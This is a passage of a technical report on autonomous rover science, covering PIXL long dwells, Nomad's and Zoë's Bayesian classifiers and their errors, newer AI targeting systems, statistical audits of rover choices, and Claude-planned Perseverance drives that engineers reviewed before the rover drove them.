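| Gabletop Mountain, sol 880 | Spinels | 500 s | 1,430 s | False selenium removed |
| Gabletop Mountain, sol 880 | Carbonates | 12,320 s | 12,620 s | Nothing |

The long dwells helped most clearly by removing errors. In five of the scans, the short measurements seemed to show traces of elements such as zinc or zirconium, but these seven false detections disappeared when the scientists included the long dwells. Geologists use trace elements to work out how a mineral formed and what fluids later passed through it, so a false detection could support a mistaken history of the rock. The result also suggests that scientists should be more cautious about faint traces in PIXL's 10-second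 data.

Estimates of the main elements changed less often. Most stayed the same within the margin of error, although a few moved noticeably, as phosphorus did at Dragon's Egg. Some of these changes may come from weighting rather than better precision. Points with long dwells count for more in the combined spectrum, so the estimate can shift if those points differ from the others.

Carbonates gained nothing because they were already common. Ten more long dwells add little when PIXL has already measured a mineral for more than three hours, but four long dwells can quadruple the time spent on a mineral that appears at only four points.

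The rare minerals' scientific value is a good reason to favour them. Phosphates could have supplied nutrients to microbes. JPL's *Perseverance's PIXL Finds Vivianite, Greigite in 'Cheyava Falls' Sample* (2025) reports that PIXL mapped vivianite, an iron phosphate, in the spotted rock that the Sapphire Canyon core came from. That map helped scientists decide that the rock held a possible sign of past life.

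Lawson and colleagues calculate that PIXL could instead use the 22.5 minutes to take 135 more short measurements, which would enlarge a typical scan by about 6%. This estimate is too high because it leaves out the time PIXL needs to move between points. At the scan's average pace of about 15 seconds per point, the number would be nearer 90, or 4%. A slightly larger map seems a small thing to give up for several times as much data on the rarest minerals.

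The long dwells did not reveal any new trace elements, however, although the team had hoped to find cerium, strontium or yttrium in the phosphates. Cerium also matters because it can interfere with SHERLOC's search for organic compounds in the same rock, but 40 seconds is probably far too short to detect cerium at the levels the scientists expect. *Rare earth element assessment in Jezero crater* (2025) concludes that measuring most of the rare earth elements, the group that includes cerium, will probably require laboratories on Earth.

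## Letting the rover interpret a site and decide where to look next

PIXL's software can detect a phosphate, but it doesn't work out how the phosphate formed or where to look for more. Other software tries to identify a rock, or infer a site's history from its minerals, and uses the result to choose the next measurement. The fullest tests have been on robots on Earth, where people can walk over to a rock and check the answer.

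### Nomad's search for meteorites

In January 2000 a team from Carnegie Mellon University took a robot named Nomad to Elephant Moraine in Antarctica, where flowing ice carries meteorites to the surface among ordinary rocks. Nomad looked for dark objects on the ice with a colour camera, then used its arm to hold a spectrometer's probe over each one. The spectrometer shone white light on the rock and measured how much the rock reflected at each wavelength.

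*Bayes Networks on Ice* (Pedersen, Apostolopoulos and Whittaker) describes the robot's classifier, a Bayesian network trained on rocks and meteorites that people had already identified. The network used these examples to estimate how often each type of rock produces a given feature, such as a peak at a certain wavelength. It then used those estimates to calculate, from a new rock's features, the probability that the rock was each type, and so the probability that it was a meteorite. The features were 13 numbers from each spectrum and eight from each picture.

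Before any measurement, the classifier assigned each rock a 10% probability of being a meteorite, or odds of 1 to 9. For the first meteorite Nomad found, the picture alone raised the probability to 23%, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. The spectrum alone raised it to 71%, multiplying the odds by about 22. If the picture and spectrum were independent evidence, together they would give odds of 1/9 × 2.7 × 22, or 6.6 to 1, which is a probability of 87%. The classifier calculated 92%, presumably because the network uses specific rock types, whose features tend to occur together, to calculate the probability.

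Pedersen (2000) reports the results of that first search in *Robotic Rock Classification and Autonomous Exploration*. The marked search area contained known meteorites, but only a guide who took no part in operating the robot knew where they were.

| Target | Meteorite, from the picture | From the spectrum | From both | What the spectrum measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basalt fragment | 31% | 29% | 49% | Partly ice |
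| The same fragment again | 37% | 19% | 37% | Partly ice |
| Basalt fragment | 24% | 36% | 58% | Partly ice |
| One of the basalt fragments again | 31% | 22% | 33% | Partly ice |
| Siltstone | 31% | 0.2% | 0.6% | Rock |
| Dolerite | 83% | 2% | 8% | Only ice |
| Black shale | 14% | 28% | 46% | Rock |
| Meteorite | 23% | 71% | 92% | Rock |

With a threshold of 50%, Nomad found the meteorite and wrongly accepted one piece of basalt. The pictures were misleading, since six of the seven readings from ordinary rocks looked more like a meteorite than the real one did. The camera lost its targets when it zoomed in, probably because the helicopter flight to the site had damaged its mount, so every rock appeared small, dark and featureless. Nomad correctly rejected the dolerite by luck, because the probe had missed the rock and measured the ice beside it.

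Over ten searches, Nomad examined 42 targets and correctly identified three meteorites. It identified two more in separate tests. It found new rocks 79% of the time and positioned its arm successfully 72% of the time. If those failures were independent, it would have completed both steps, which come before classification, for only about 57% of rocks. The cold had also disabled the switch that sensed when the probe was just above a rock, so a person had to stop the arm each time before it drove the probe into the ground. Apostolopoulos, Pedersen and colleagues (2001) list the unreliable placement of sensors among the expedition's main difficulties in *Robotic Antarctic Meteorite Search*, along with the robot's limited speed and coverage.

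### Rocks missing from the training set

Many rocks at Elephant Moraine had reddish rust stains because hot water had altered them long ago. Rust produces a strong peak in the spectrum at 900 nanometres. Many meteorites have the same peak because they contain metallic iron, which can also rust. The team had not expected stained rocks in the area and had none in its training set, so the classifier kept confusing them with meteorites.

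The team retrained the classifier on readings that Nomad had taken at the moraine from eight rocks and two meteorites. This improved its results on other samples, but it still did badly on the stained rocks. More examples help little if two kinds of rock give similar readings on the only instrument that measures them. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that in areas with stained rocks the robot would need another sensor, such as a metal detector or a magnetometer.

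SpaceNews reported that Nomad also misclassified one meteorite as an ordinary rock and encountered another of a type so rare that it had no data on it. Nomad marked the rare one as interesting without identifying it, which was probably the best it could do. People learned of the misclassification because a meteorite expert was on the ice with the robot.

### From minerals to a history of the site

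Nomad judged each rock separately. A geologist also wants to know how the whole site formed, and chooses each new measurement partly to answer that question. In *Planetary Robotic Exploration Driven by Science Hypotheses for Geologic Mapping*, Candela, Thompson and colleagues (2017) proposed giving a robot a hypothesis map, which holds a probability for each possible explanation at each place. They tested this on the geology of a mining district at Cuprite, Nevada. The software chose routes for the information they would provide, and these did better than routes planned without regard to the science.

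*Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* (Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of such a map on Zoë, a two-metre-long solar-powered rover, at three sites in the deserts of Arizona and Utah. The rover had to work out the origin of the ground it crossed, choosing among six possibilities in the first year. These included deposits from rivers, lakes or seas; volcanic rock; alteration by hot water (hydrothermal); and near-surface changes such as soil formation.

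Before each trial, scientists used aerial photographs and spectra taken from an aircraft to divide a map of the site into units. They treated all the ground within a unit as having the same origin. This assumption lets a rover draw conclusions about places it never visits, but it also means that a mistake made at one stop affects the conclusions about the whole unit.

At each stop, and along the way, Zoë followed the same procedure:

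1. It measured the light reflected from the ground, mainly with a spectrometer on its mast.
2. Tetracorder, a program with decades of use in mapping minerals, compared the dips in the spectrum with those of hundreds of known materials. The clay mineral kaolinite, for example, has a distinctive dip near 2.2 micrometres. Tetracorder checks several parts of the spectrum separately, so it can find more than one mineral in a single reading.
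3. The rover looked up each mineral in a table of possible origins that the scientists had written.
4. It raised the probability of the origins that fitted and lowered the others, for the whole unit.
5. It chose the most uncertain place within 50 metres and planned a route there.

Noe Dobrea and colleagues say step 4 uses Bayesian inference but don't give the formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a unit has a 50% chance of being a river or lake deposit and a 25% chance each of being hydrothermal or having formed as soil. Zoë finds kaolinite, which hot water can produce but which also forms when rock slowly weathers into soil.

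| Origin | Probability before | Chance of finding kaolinite if this is the origin | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River or lake | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Hydrothermal | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| Soil formation | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 37.5% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.40. Finding kaolinite makes a river or lake deposit less likely, but doesn't help distinguish the other two origins, because kaolinite is equally likely under both. Finding a mineral that fits every origin, such as calcite in the table for the second year, should leave the probabilities almost unchanged. A combination of minerals is more useful, because fewer origins can explain all of them.

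For step 5, Zoë measured uncertainty by counting the origins still possible at each place. Suppose one spot 30 metres away has three possible origins and another 80 metres away has four. With a 50-metre limit, the rover goes to the nearer spot. With a 100-metre limit, it goes to the farther one.

Counting possible origins is quick but crude. A place with three possible origins, at probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, ranks above a place split evenly between two, although the second is far more uncertain. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is about 0.16 bits for the first place and 1 bit for the second. A designer who adopted Zoë's approach would do better to use entropy or a similar measure.

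### Three sites and three ways of working

The first site, Black Point Lava Flow in Arizona, was mostly flat and had simple geology, so the team used it to practise. Blue Canyon, also in Arizona, was rugged, with sandstone, shale and layers of coal, some of which had once caught fire. The team went a year later, in October 2022, to Yellow Cat Flat in Utah, which has deposits from ancient rivers and lakes and almost no plants to hide the ground.

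At each site, the researchers compared three ways of exploring:

- **Directed by people.** Five scientists, working remotely, chose every stop and spent hours studying the data from it. They could ask for more measurements before sending the rover on.
- **Directed by the rover.** Zoë used its hypothesis map to choose its own stops. At Yellow Cat Flat the scientists could also suggest stops, which took priority if the rover came within 50 metres of them.
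- **Joint exploration.** In Arizona, Zoë drove to stops that the scientists had chosen and met a person playing the part of an astronaut. In Utah, it explored with its hypothesis map while two such astronauts followed their own route, and they met at agreed places.

The astronauts were planetary scientists. They dug trenches, collected samples and climbed to outcrops that the rover couldn't reach, and Zoë then measured some of the samples. Noe Dobrea and colleagues give detailed rates only for Yellow Cat Flat.

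| | Directed by people | By the rover, 50 m limit | By the rover, 100 m limit | Joint (rover's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 20.9 h | 9.0 h | 3.4 h | 12.5 h |
| Mast spectra per hour | 12.4 | 42.9 | 92.7 | 18.5 |
| Camera images per hour | 11.5 | 42.0 | 63.2 | 9.8 |
| Infrared readings at close range, per hour | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Stops per hour | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
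| Distance per hour | 0.40 km | 0.59 km | 0.87 km | 0.24 km |

The rover collected spectra about three and a half times as fast when it chose its own stops within 50 metres. The run with the 100-metre limit was faster still, partly because the team left out most of the close-range measurements. Breakdowns slowed the rover during the joint trial, but the astronauts carried on, averaging 2.8 stops and 1.9 samples an hour.

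For a Mars mission, the gain per command cycle matters more than the gain per hour. Judging by the rates, the rover took about 260 mast spectra at about ten stops when people directed it. Each stop needed at least one round of data and commands, so it took roughly 26 spectra per cycle. When it directed itself with the 50-metre limit, it took about 390 spectra, apparently in two cycles, or nearly 200 per cycle. These estimates come from rounded figures, but rounding can't explain a roughly sevenfold difference.

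At a typical stop, the scientists took five or six close-range infrared readings, while the rover took about one.

### Whether more data meant better answers

Noe Dobrea and colleagues measure scientific yield by the rate of data collection. The rover clearly did better than the scientists by that measure, but its probabilities settled within 10 to 20 measurements, and hundreds more did not change the most likely origin. The researchers argue that more data still makes an unexpected discovery more likely, which is reasonable, though the trial was too short to test it.

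Zoë's conclusions at Yellow Cat Flat were good. Its starting map, made from the aircraft's data, favoured hydrothermal or metamorphic origins for most of the units. Zoë's own measurements changed the favoured origin to a river, lake or sea in seven of the eight units for which the researchers list a result. In the eighth, that origin was roughly tied with two others. A geologist who independently surveyed the site agreed that rivers and lakes had laid down the deposits.

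The scientists' answer was more complete. They concluded that the ground began as sediment and that hot water and mild metamorphism later altered it. The geologist also found signs of mild metamorphism, and of soil formation. Zoë's map could not show the order of events. In many units it gave a 10 to 20% probability to hydrothermal alteration or to changes near the surface, and the researchers came to read this as a sign that something had altered the sediment later. But a map with 70% for one origin and 20% for another could equally reflect uncertainty about which was right.

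The comparison supports only limited conclusions because the same five scientists took part in all three modes. The researchers ran the human-directed trial first and fixed the rover's starting map before that trial, which kept most of what the scientists learned from affecting the rover's first cycle. At Yellow Cat Flat, however, the scientists could revise the map and suggest new stops before the second cycle. They knew the results of both earlier trials by the time of the joint trial, so it can show what astronauts add but not which mode is best.

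People also held the close-range instruments by hand. When the rover was in charge, they measured a fixed spot 20 centimetres in front of it, so that nobody could choose a better one. This kept the comparison fair, but it meant that Zoë didn't have to position instruments with an arm, which had caused so much trouble for Nomad. Zoë also had satellite navigation and a processor with about 20 times the clock speed of Curiosity's. A Mars rover would work much more slowly, but it would also save more time by choosing its own stops, because each wait for the scientists would last about a sol instead of a few hours.

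### The kaolinite error

In the first year, Zoë repeatedly identified kaolinite correctly and took it as evidence that hot water had altered the ground. The scientists' table listed a hydrothermal origin for kaolinite but left out soil formation, so the rover could not give that explanation any weight.

The table also covered too few minerals. The scientists had included only some of the minerals in Tetracorder's library because the time needed to use the table grew with the square of the number of entries. Since few other minerals could indicate a different origin, one faulty entry could have a large effect.

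In the invented example, such an error can grow quickly. Suppose the incomplete table gives kaolinite a 5% chance of appearing in soil instead of 60%, and the rover treats each new reading as independent evidence.

| Kaolinite readings | Hydrothermal, complete table | Soil, complete table | Hydrothermal, incomplete table | Soil, incomplete table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
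| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 57% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 81% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 48% | 48% | 93% | Below 0.1% |

With the complete table, the rover splits its probability between two explanations, which is right given this evidence. With the incomplete table, three correct identifications lead it to assign 93% probability to an explanation that may be wrong, and finding more kaolinite raises that probability further.

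Tetracorder estimates how well a spectrum matches kaolinite, not whether kaolinite implies hot water. High confidence in the mineral therefore gave no warning of the error, and a perfect match would have pushed the rover further towards the wrong conclusion. A mission that displayed only one confidence figure beside each result could easily mislead its reviewers, who need to see separately the software's confidence in the mineral and how it inferred an origin from that mineral.

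Such an omission can also steer the rover away from the evidence that would correct it. Zoë looked for places with many possible origins, and leaving one out makes a place's origin seem more certain than it is. In the example, a rover with the complete table has a good reason to go back and look for a mineral that would distinguish the two explanations, while one with the incomplete table would probably explore somewhere else.

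### Why the rover did not call home

Zoë's designers planned for the rover to contact the scientists if it made an observation that it could not fit into the hypothesis map, such as a mineral with no listed origin. The scientists would then revise the hypotheses.

Kaolinite did not meet that condition because it was in the table with an origin listed. The rule can catch a mineral that the scientists left out of the table, but not one whose list of origins is incomplete.

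A more sensitive rule, based on how unlikely each observation was, would not have helped in the invented example either. With the incomplete table, the rover initially assigns kaolinite a probability of 26%, which is too high for such a rule to flag. That probability rises to 42% after one kaolinite reading and 52% after two, because each reading increases the rover's confidence in the wrong explanation.

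Noe Dobrea and colleagues do not say who first noticed the error. The geologist who surveyed each site was not one of the five scientists, so the team had an independent check. In the first year, the scientists received Zoë's data at every stop but did not look at its updated hypothesis map during the traverse. The rover-directed trials in Arizona had only one command cycle each. The researchers believe that if there had been a second cycle and the scientists had reviewed the map before it, they would have found the problem in time to correct it.

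They made several changes for Yellow Cat Flat:

- They included many more minerals. To keep the computing time down, they split the table in two. The first part matched each spectrum to a mineral or a class of similar minerals, and the second matched those to origins.
- The rover worked through several stops without interruption and sent its data and updated map at the end of the day. Reporting at every stop had slowed it down in the first year.
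- The scientists checked the map against the data, and could correct it before the next day's work.

The new table was better, but as published it still has two rows for kaolinite, one marked with two origins and the other with three. A designer could catch such mistakes before a mission by giving the software each mineral in turn and asking a geologist who had not written the table to check the origins it produced. This would need no rover, and a few hundred minerals would probably take no more than a few days.

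### Newer systems and how far their tests go

To show that a system makes scientific decisions, Wang and colleagues require an explicit objective, choices that change in response to the evidence the system collects, and a comparison with a meaningful alternative. Zoë's trials broadly meet this standard. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use much more powerful AI, but their tests address narrower questions.

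*AI Space Cortex* describes software for a lander on an icy moon that uses large language models to decide where to dig. A vision program divides a picture of the surface into pieces. A language model that can interpret images then picks out the scientifically interesting ones, and more conventional software moves the arm. A display shows people the reasons for the system's choices. The team tested the system at JPL on a laboratory copy of a lander's arm. It had to choose a site, collect a sample and deliver it to an instrument while the researchers introduced faults.

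These tests suit the project's main aim of recovering from faults without help from Earth. They are weaker evidence about the choice of site, because a laboratory surface has no real geological history that could prove the model wrong. Judging each piece separately also simplifies the task by leaving out the piece's surroundings. Wang and colleagues point out that an outcrop's shape and the materials beside it are part of the evidence. A pale fragment might come from the local bedrock or from far away, and a close-up may not show which.

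A language model would probably list soil among the places kaolinite can form, because its training data covers far more geology than five scientists could put in a table. But Zoë's team could find the gap in their table by reading a row. Nobody can read through a language model that way, so a mission would have to look for gaps by testing it on many rocks of known origin.

**Curiosity scores.** Baydemir (2025), in *ARTPS*, proposes ranking targets by a "curiosity score", which is a weighted sum of five measurements from a picture:

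C = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃ + α₄x₄ + α₅x₅.

One measurement is how closely a region resembles known targets of value. Two others measure how unusual it looks, partly by using a program that has learned to reproduce ordinary pictures and reproduces unfamiliar ones poorly. The last two measure how much the region's depth varies and how rough it is. The software learns how much weight to give each measurement, but no weight can be negative.

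Under that restriction, roughness can raise a rock's score but never lower it, so a smooth, flat mudstone starts at a disadvantage even if it is what the scientists want. In AEGIS, by contrast, scientists can ask for either high or low values of each property.

Baydemir used 2,847 archived pictures from Curiosity and Perseverance and did not run the system on a rover. The "field conditions" in the results are types of picture, such as those with many shadows. The false positive rate was 8.9% overall and 19.8% for distant ground. Those rates are high for rare finds. If one candidate in a hundred were unusual and the software caught every one, about nine in ten of its alerts would still be false at the 8.9% rate.

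The paper also says that the rankings agree with expert judgment, but it doesn't explain who the experts were or how they ranked the targets. This makes a high agreement score hard to interpret, because an expert ranking rocks for drilling would presumably choose differently from one ranking them for a photograph.

**Replaceable modules.** *MANTLE* (Durai and Doran, 2026) describes a way to teach a rover something new after it has landed. One large network stays on board permanently and turns pictures into general-purpose features. Small modules use those features for particular tasks, and people can train a new module on Earth and send it to the rover without changing the rest. The permanent network takes about 85 megabytes, while the paper's two modules take 0.4 and 2.9 megabytes.

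One module sorts orbital pictures into seven types of terrain, such as craters and dark dunes. It classified 92.6% of 336 test pictures correctly. The other outlines boulders in Curiosity's pictures. The researchers tested it on 53 pictures from later in the rover's journey than any it was trained on, which is a fairer test than using training and test pictures from the same places. Its score was 0.735, measured as the area where its outline and the correct one overlapped divided by the total area the two covered. That is slightly below the 0.753 it scored on pictures from earlier in the journey.

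All of this took place on computers on Earth. Durai and Doran have yet to send a module over a realistic link or run the system on a processor like those used in space. Memory could be a problem on older rovers. AEGIS can use only 16 megabytes on Curiosity, and the permanent network would take up about 22 even when compressed. The two modules recognise landforms and boulders but don't interpret a site, so a later program or a person would have to decide what those features mean.

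Being easy to update would still have helped a rover in Zoë's position, but only after someone found the mistake. The correction for kaolinite was one extra mark in a table, which even a slow radio link could transmit quickly.

**Mass spectra.** Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover, which has not yet launched, will drill up to two metres into Mars and study the samples on board. Scientists hope to find organic compounds with its mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules and their fragments by mass. NASA researchers have trained machine-learning programs on spectra from laboratory versions of the instrument. They first want to help people on Earth sort new results quickly enough to plan the next measurement, and in the longer term to have the software make decisions on board.

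Laboratory samples are a sensible place to start because people know what is in them, but tests on them cannot show how the programs would handle a Martian mixture missing from their training data. Nomad had this problem with rust-stained rocks. Even a program that correctly identified an organic molecule would leave open the harder question of whether it came from ancient life, a meteorite, chemistry without life or contamination from the rover itself.

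## Checking the rover's choices from Earth

A wrong choice can look normal in a rover's records. PIXL's software treated false copper points like real ones, and Zoë's confidence in its kaolinite error grew with each reading. People therefore have to search for errors deliberately. They can look for them before the software runs, limit what it can do while it runs, and audit its choices once the data reach Earth.

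Many of the numbers below come from a hypothetical case in which a rover's targeting software outlines 2,000 candidate rocks across 30 stops. The software picks one rock at each stop and rejects the other 1,970.

### Before use: approve the criteria and replay them

The team first writes down what the software should pick, in words as well as in settings, because a geologist can challenge "large, pale outcrop within seven metres" more easily than a list of weights. The team also decides in advance what counts as an error. Otherwise, if the software picks a patch of pale soil, the team will be tempted to call it an acceptable second choice.

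The next step is to replay the software on pictures that the rover has already taken:

1. The team chooses scenes from every type of ground on the planned route, including soil with no suitable rock, where Opportunity's software made most of its mistakes.
2. Two geologists separately mark the rocks they would pick, before either sees the software's choices.
3. The team runs the software on the same scenes and compares all three sets of picks.
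4. If the team changes the settings, it tests them again on scenes that nobody used for tuning.

The geologists should work only from the picture the rover had, and in limited time. Wang and colleagues make this a condition of any fair comparison between people and targeting software, because someone who has seen the later data can easily find a better rock. The test is also limited by how often the geologists agree with each other. If they agree on only 80% of the scenes, a program that agrees with either of them 80% of the time is doing about as well as the test can measure.

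A replay can't test whether the laser would have hit the chosen rock, and old pictures may not resemble the ground ahead. The approval should therefore specify the software version, the settings and the types of ground it covers.

### During use: when the rover should abstain or ask

For low-stakes choices such as laser targets, the rover should skip a doubtful target or make a measurement the team has already approved, and flag the case for later. It should wait for an answer from Earth only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

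| What the rover finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| No candidate passes the filters | Makes an approved measurement that needs no target, such as a panorama |
| The Sun is in the picture, or the distances are unreliable | Abstains and records the reason |
| The best two candidates have nearly equal scores | Measures the first and flags both |
| A candidate looks unlike anything in earlier pictures | Takes a detailed photograph and flags it |
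| Two detectors disagree about an element | Repeats the reading if there is time, and takes no further action based on it |
| The next step would seal a tube or end work at a site | Waits at a checkpoint, where only a person's decision lets it continue |

Each condition needs a numerical threshold. Suppose two scores are "nearly equal" if they differ by 0.05 or less. In the earlier example of AEGIS scoring, the pale slab scored 1.05 and the patch of soil 1.00, so the rover would measure the slab and flag both. A wider margin would catch more doubtful choices but give people more to review.

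The log must also distinguish a measurement that found nothing from one that failed. Wang and colleagues point out that a negative result can count against a hypothesis only if the measurement was valid. For example, scientists can't learn anything about a rock from a laser reading that shows no chlorine if the laser was out of focus.

Abstaining can make software look better than it is. A program that skipped 20 of the 30 stops and chose correctly at the other 10 would have no wrong picks, but it would have wasted most of the afternoons. The team should report the number of abstentions beside the error rate.

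### What the rover should send home

Reviewers need enough information to reconstruct each choice, including information about the rocks the rover did not choose. The table lists a possible data package for the invented case, in the order the rover would normally send it. The sizes are illustrative.

| Data | Size | What reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Score, measured properties and deciding rule or filter for all 2,000 candidates | 0.1 MB | Whether the software followed its criteria, and which rocks nearly won |
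| Outline and close-cropped picture of each of the 30 picks | 1.5 MB | Whether each pick is a rock of the right kind |
| Separate raw readings from each detector, for 45 points where a chemical rule fired | 0.7 MB | Whether the signal came from the element or from something else |
| Outline and cropped picture of the runner-up at each stop | 1.5 MB | Whether the ranking makes sense |
| Cropped pictures of 100 other rejected candidates | 5 MB | Whether the software passed over good rocks |
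| Two whole pictures, chosen at random | 4 MB | Whether it failed to outline some rocks at all |

The most useful data for checking the rover's choices are often the smallest. A PIXL spectrum has 4,096 channels, so at two bytes per channel, the separate readings from its two detectors take about 16 kilobytes per point. A scan of 2,337 points would take about 38 megabytes before compression. PIXL doesn't record a rule number for each point, but adding one at one byte per point would take only about 2 kilobytes more.

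If the rover sends data in strict order of priority and can send only 4 megabytes, the first four items take up 3.8 and almost no evidence about the other rejected rocks reaches Earth. If this happens after every drive, the team will learn much about false positives and very little about false negatives. The mission could instead reserve a quarter of the volume for rejected candidates and whole pictures, and send fewer runners-up. If the rover has enough memory, it should keep the data it hasn't sent until the audit is over.

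Urgency can change the order too. If people will decide tomorrow whether to grind a rock, the raw readings from that rock should come before everything except the log.

Software can help with the ranking. *Life in the Atacama* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments in which a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert detected rocks in its pictures and used them to select which data to return. The rover also looked for novel images and for boundaries between geological units. In each kind of experiment, analysing pictures on board improved the quality of the data scientists received.

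The software that chose the rocks shouldn't also choose all the evidence used to audit its choices. If it can't detect dark rocks, it will also give pictures of them a low priority. A random number generator should select some of the pictures, because its selection doesn't depend on what the software can recognise.

### Afterwards: how many choices to check

Suppose 5% of a program's picks are wrong and a reviewer checks 59 picks at random. Each pick checked has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 59 are correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

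This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only 70% of them, the program seems to have an error rate of 3.5%, and the number of checks rises to 85.

| Share of picks that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing an error | If the reviewer notices 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 20 |
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |

If 59 checks reveal no errors, the true rate could still be almost 5%.

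At its usual pace on Perseverance, AEGIS takes nearly ten months to pick 59 targets. The team might as well check every one, since there are so few and SuperCam's photographs make checking easy. Random checks are more useful for software like PIXL's, which makes thousands of small decisions in a night.

Rejected rocks are much harder to audit. Suppose that five of the 1,970 rejected candidates were good rocks that the software should have picked. If a reviewer looks at 100 of the rejects at random, the chance of missing all five is

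(1870/1970) × (1869/1969) × (1868/1968) × (1867/1967) × (1866/1966) ≈ 0.77.

The chance of finding at least one is therefore only about 23%. To raise it to 95%, the reviewer would have to look at nearly 890 rejects.

Reviewers can work more efficiently by starting with near misses and unusual rejects, where good rocks are most likely to be. Near misses came close to the winning score or narrowly failed a filter, for example by being just under the size limit. Unusual rejects differ most from the rest in brightness or shape. Suppose these two groups contain 200 rocks, including four of the five good ones. A reviewer who looked at 100 of the 200 at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one good rock. The benefit depends on how concentrated the good rocks are in these groups, but in the tests on Curiosity's pictures, the best novelty method found more than twice as many unfamiliar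 targets as random choice did.

A targeted search can't be used to estimate the error rate because it deliberately selects untypical rocks, so perhaps 20 of the 100 checks should remain random. Twenty checks alone give only a rough estimate. Even if none of them turned up a good rock, as many as 14% of the rejects, or about 270 rocks, could still be good. But random checks from successive batches of drives can be combined, as long as the ground and the settings stay the same.

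A person marks the rocks in a few whole pictures before seeing the software's outlines, to find any rocks the software missed. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting which places a rover could not reach, which observations it rejected, and whether its choices changed the mix of samples.

### A new terrain needs a new audit

A program's error rate depends on the kind of ground it is working on. Suppose that a program makes 190 correct picks on familiar bedrock, then drives onto a different surface and gets five of its first ten picks wrong. Its overall error rate is only 2.5%, even though half its picks on the new surface are wrong. Counting errors separately for each surface would show the problem.

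In October 2026, for example, Perseverance was driving towards an area named Idubi, where the science team hopes to find traces of ancient hydrothermal systems, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Rocks altered by hot water may differ from their neighbours in colour and texture, so the usual preference for pale outcrop could lead the rover to choose a different kind of rock there, and few of the older pictures would show whether it does.

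Reasons to start again include a new geological unit on the orbital map, a change of season or driving direction that alters the lighting, new software, a new target profile, and a sudden jump in the number of candidates or abstentions. The team can then check every one of the first picks. Ten checks have an 89% chance of revealing a problem that affects a fifth of the picks, but only a 40% chance if it affects a twentieth. Ten checks are enough to catch a serious failure early, and the audit can then continue.

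### The drives that Claude planned

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance followed two routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. These drives are a useful example of experts reviewing AI output before a rover acts on it, although Claude planned routes rather than choosing rocks.

Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then set waypoints to take the rover safely past them. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* explains that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised it. Claude also wrote the commands in the language that rover planners use.

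Engineers then ran the commands through the simulation the mission uses every day. According to JPL, they verified more than 500,000 variables to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. The simulation also projected the rover's position along the route and predicted hazards. The rover drivers also reviewed the plan and made only minor changes. One part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

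The published accounts differ on what information Claude had. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, while Anthropic says the drivers had ground-level pictures that Claude lacked. JPL may have meant only the orbital data. The difference matters because the one change Anthropic describes came from the ground-level pictures.

A simulation's half a million variables can share the same error, so they don't provide half a million independent checks. If its map shows a ripple in the wrong place, every predicted wheel position near the ripple may be consistent and still be wrong. The drivers improved the route by looking at different evidence. To get the same benefit when reviewing rock choices, a mission should give reviewers evidence the software didn't have, such as a view from another angle or a reading from a second instrument.

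### Why a safe route says little about the rocks

When engineers check a route, they need to know whether the commands will run and whether the rover will stay out of danger. They know the rover's dimensions and how its software behaves, so they can calculate much of the answer. They have no comparable way to simulate how an unfamiliar rock formed.

The check also tests Claude's labels only where they affect safety. If Claude had mistaken a flat patch of cemented soil for bedrock, the rover could have crossed it without trouble, and neither the simulation nor the drive would have revealed the mistake. The AutoNav software also looks for hazards between waypoints, so a successful drive doesn't test the plan alone. The drives are good evidence that Claude could plan a usable route with expert review, but almost no evidence of how well it identifies rocks.

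JPL could test the labels with fairly little work. The rover took pictures along both routes, so a geologist could choose places at random, identify the ground from those pictures and compare the results with Claude's labels. If the geologist checked 59 labels and agreed with all of them, that would suggest an error rate below about 5% for that kind of ground. The test would show whether Claude could tell bedrock from sand, but not whether it could tell one type of bedrock from another.

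AI planning does not seem to have become routine since then. In October 2026, JPL still said that rover planners on Earth selected the waypoints. But AI may come to help with choosing rocks as well as routes. When JPL announced the drives, Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the mission, said that such tools could also search large numbers of rover images and flag interesting features for the science team. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route. If software similarly speeds up the search for interesting rocks, people could use some of the time saved to audit the images it doesn't flag.

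### How often remote teams are wrong

People on Earth can audit the rover's choices only if they can recognise a mistake. Researchers have tested this in field trials where scientists studied a site through a rover and geologists then walked over the same ground.

CanMars, a Canadian-led rehearsal for Perseverance's mission, took place in Utah in 2015 and 2016. *The CanMars Mars Sample Return analogue mission* lists comparing remote sample selection with selection on foot as one of the main aims. The science team worked in Ontario and did not know where the rover was. Each day the team sent commands, and a crew in Utah collected the data, mostly with hand-held versions of Perseverance's instruments. The crew also collected the eight samples the scientists selected.

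*Field and laboratory validation of remote rover operations Science Team findings* (Caudill, Osinski and colleagues, 2019) compared the remote team's conclusions with a separate survey of the site and with laboratory tests.

| What the remote team concluded | What the survey and laboratory found |
|---|---|
| Rivers and lakes had laid down the rocks | The same |
| The mudstones contained clay, with some gypsum | The same, but gypsum was much more widespread just below the surface |
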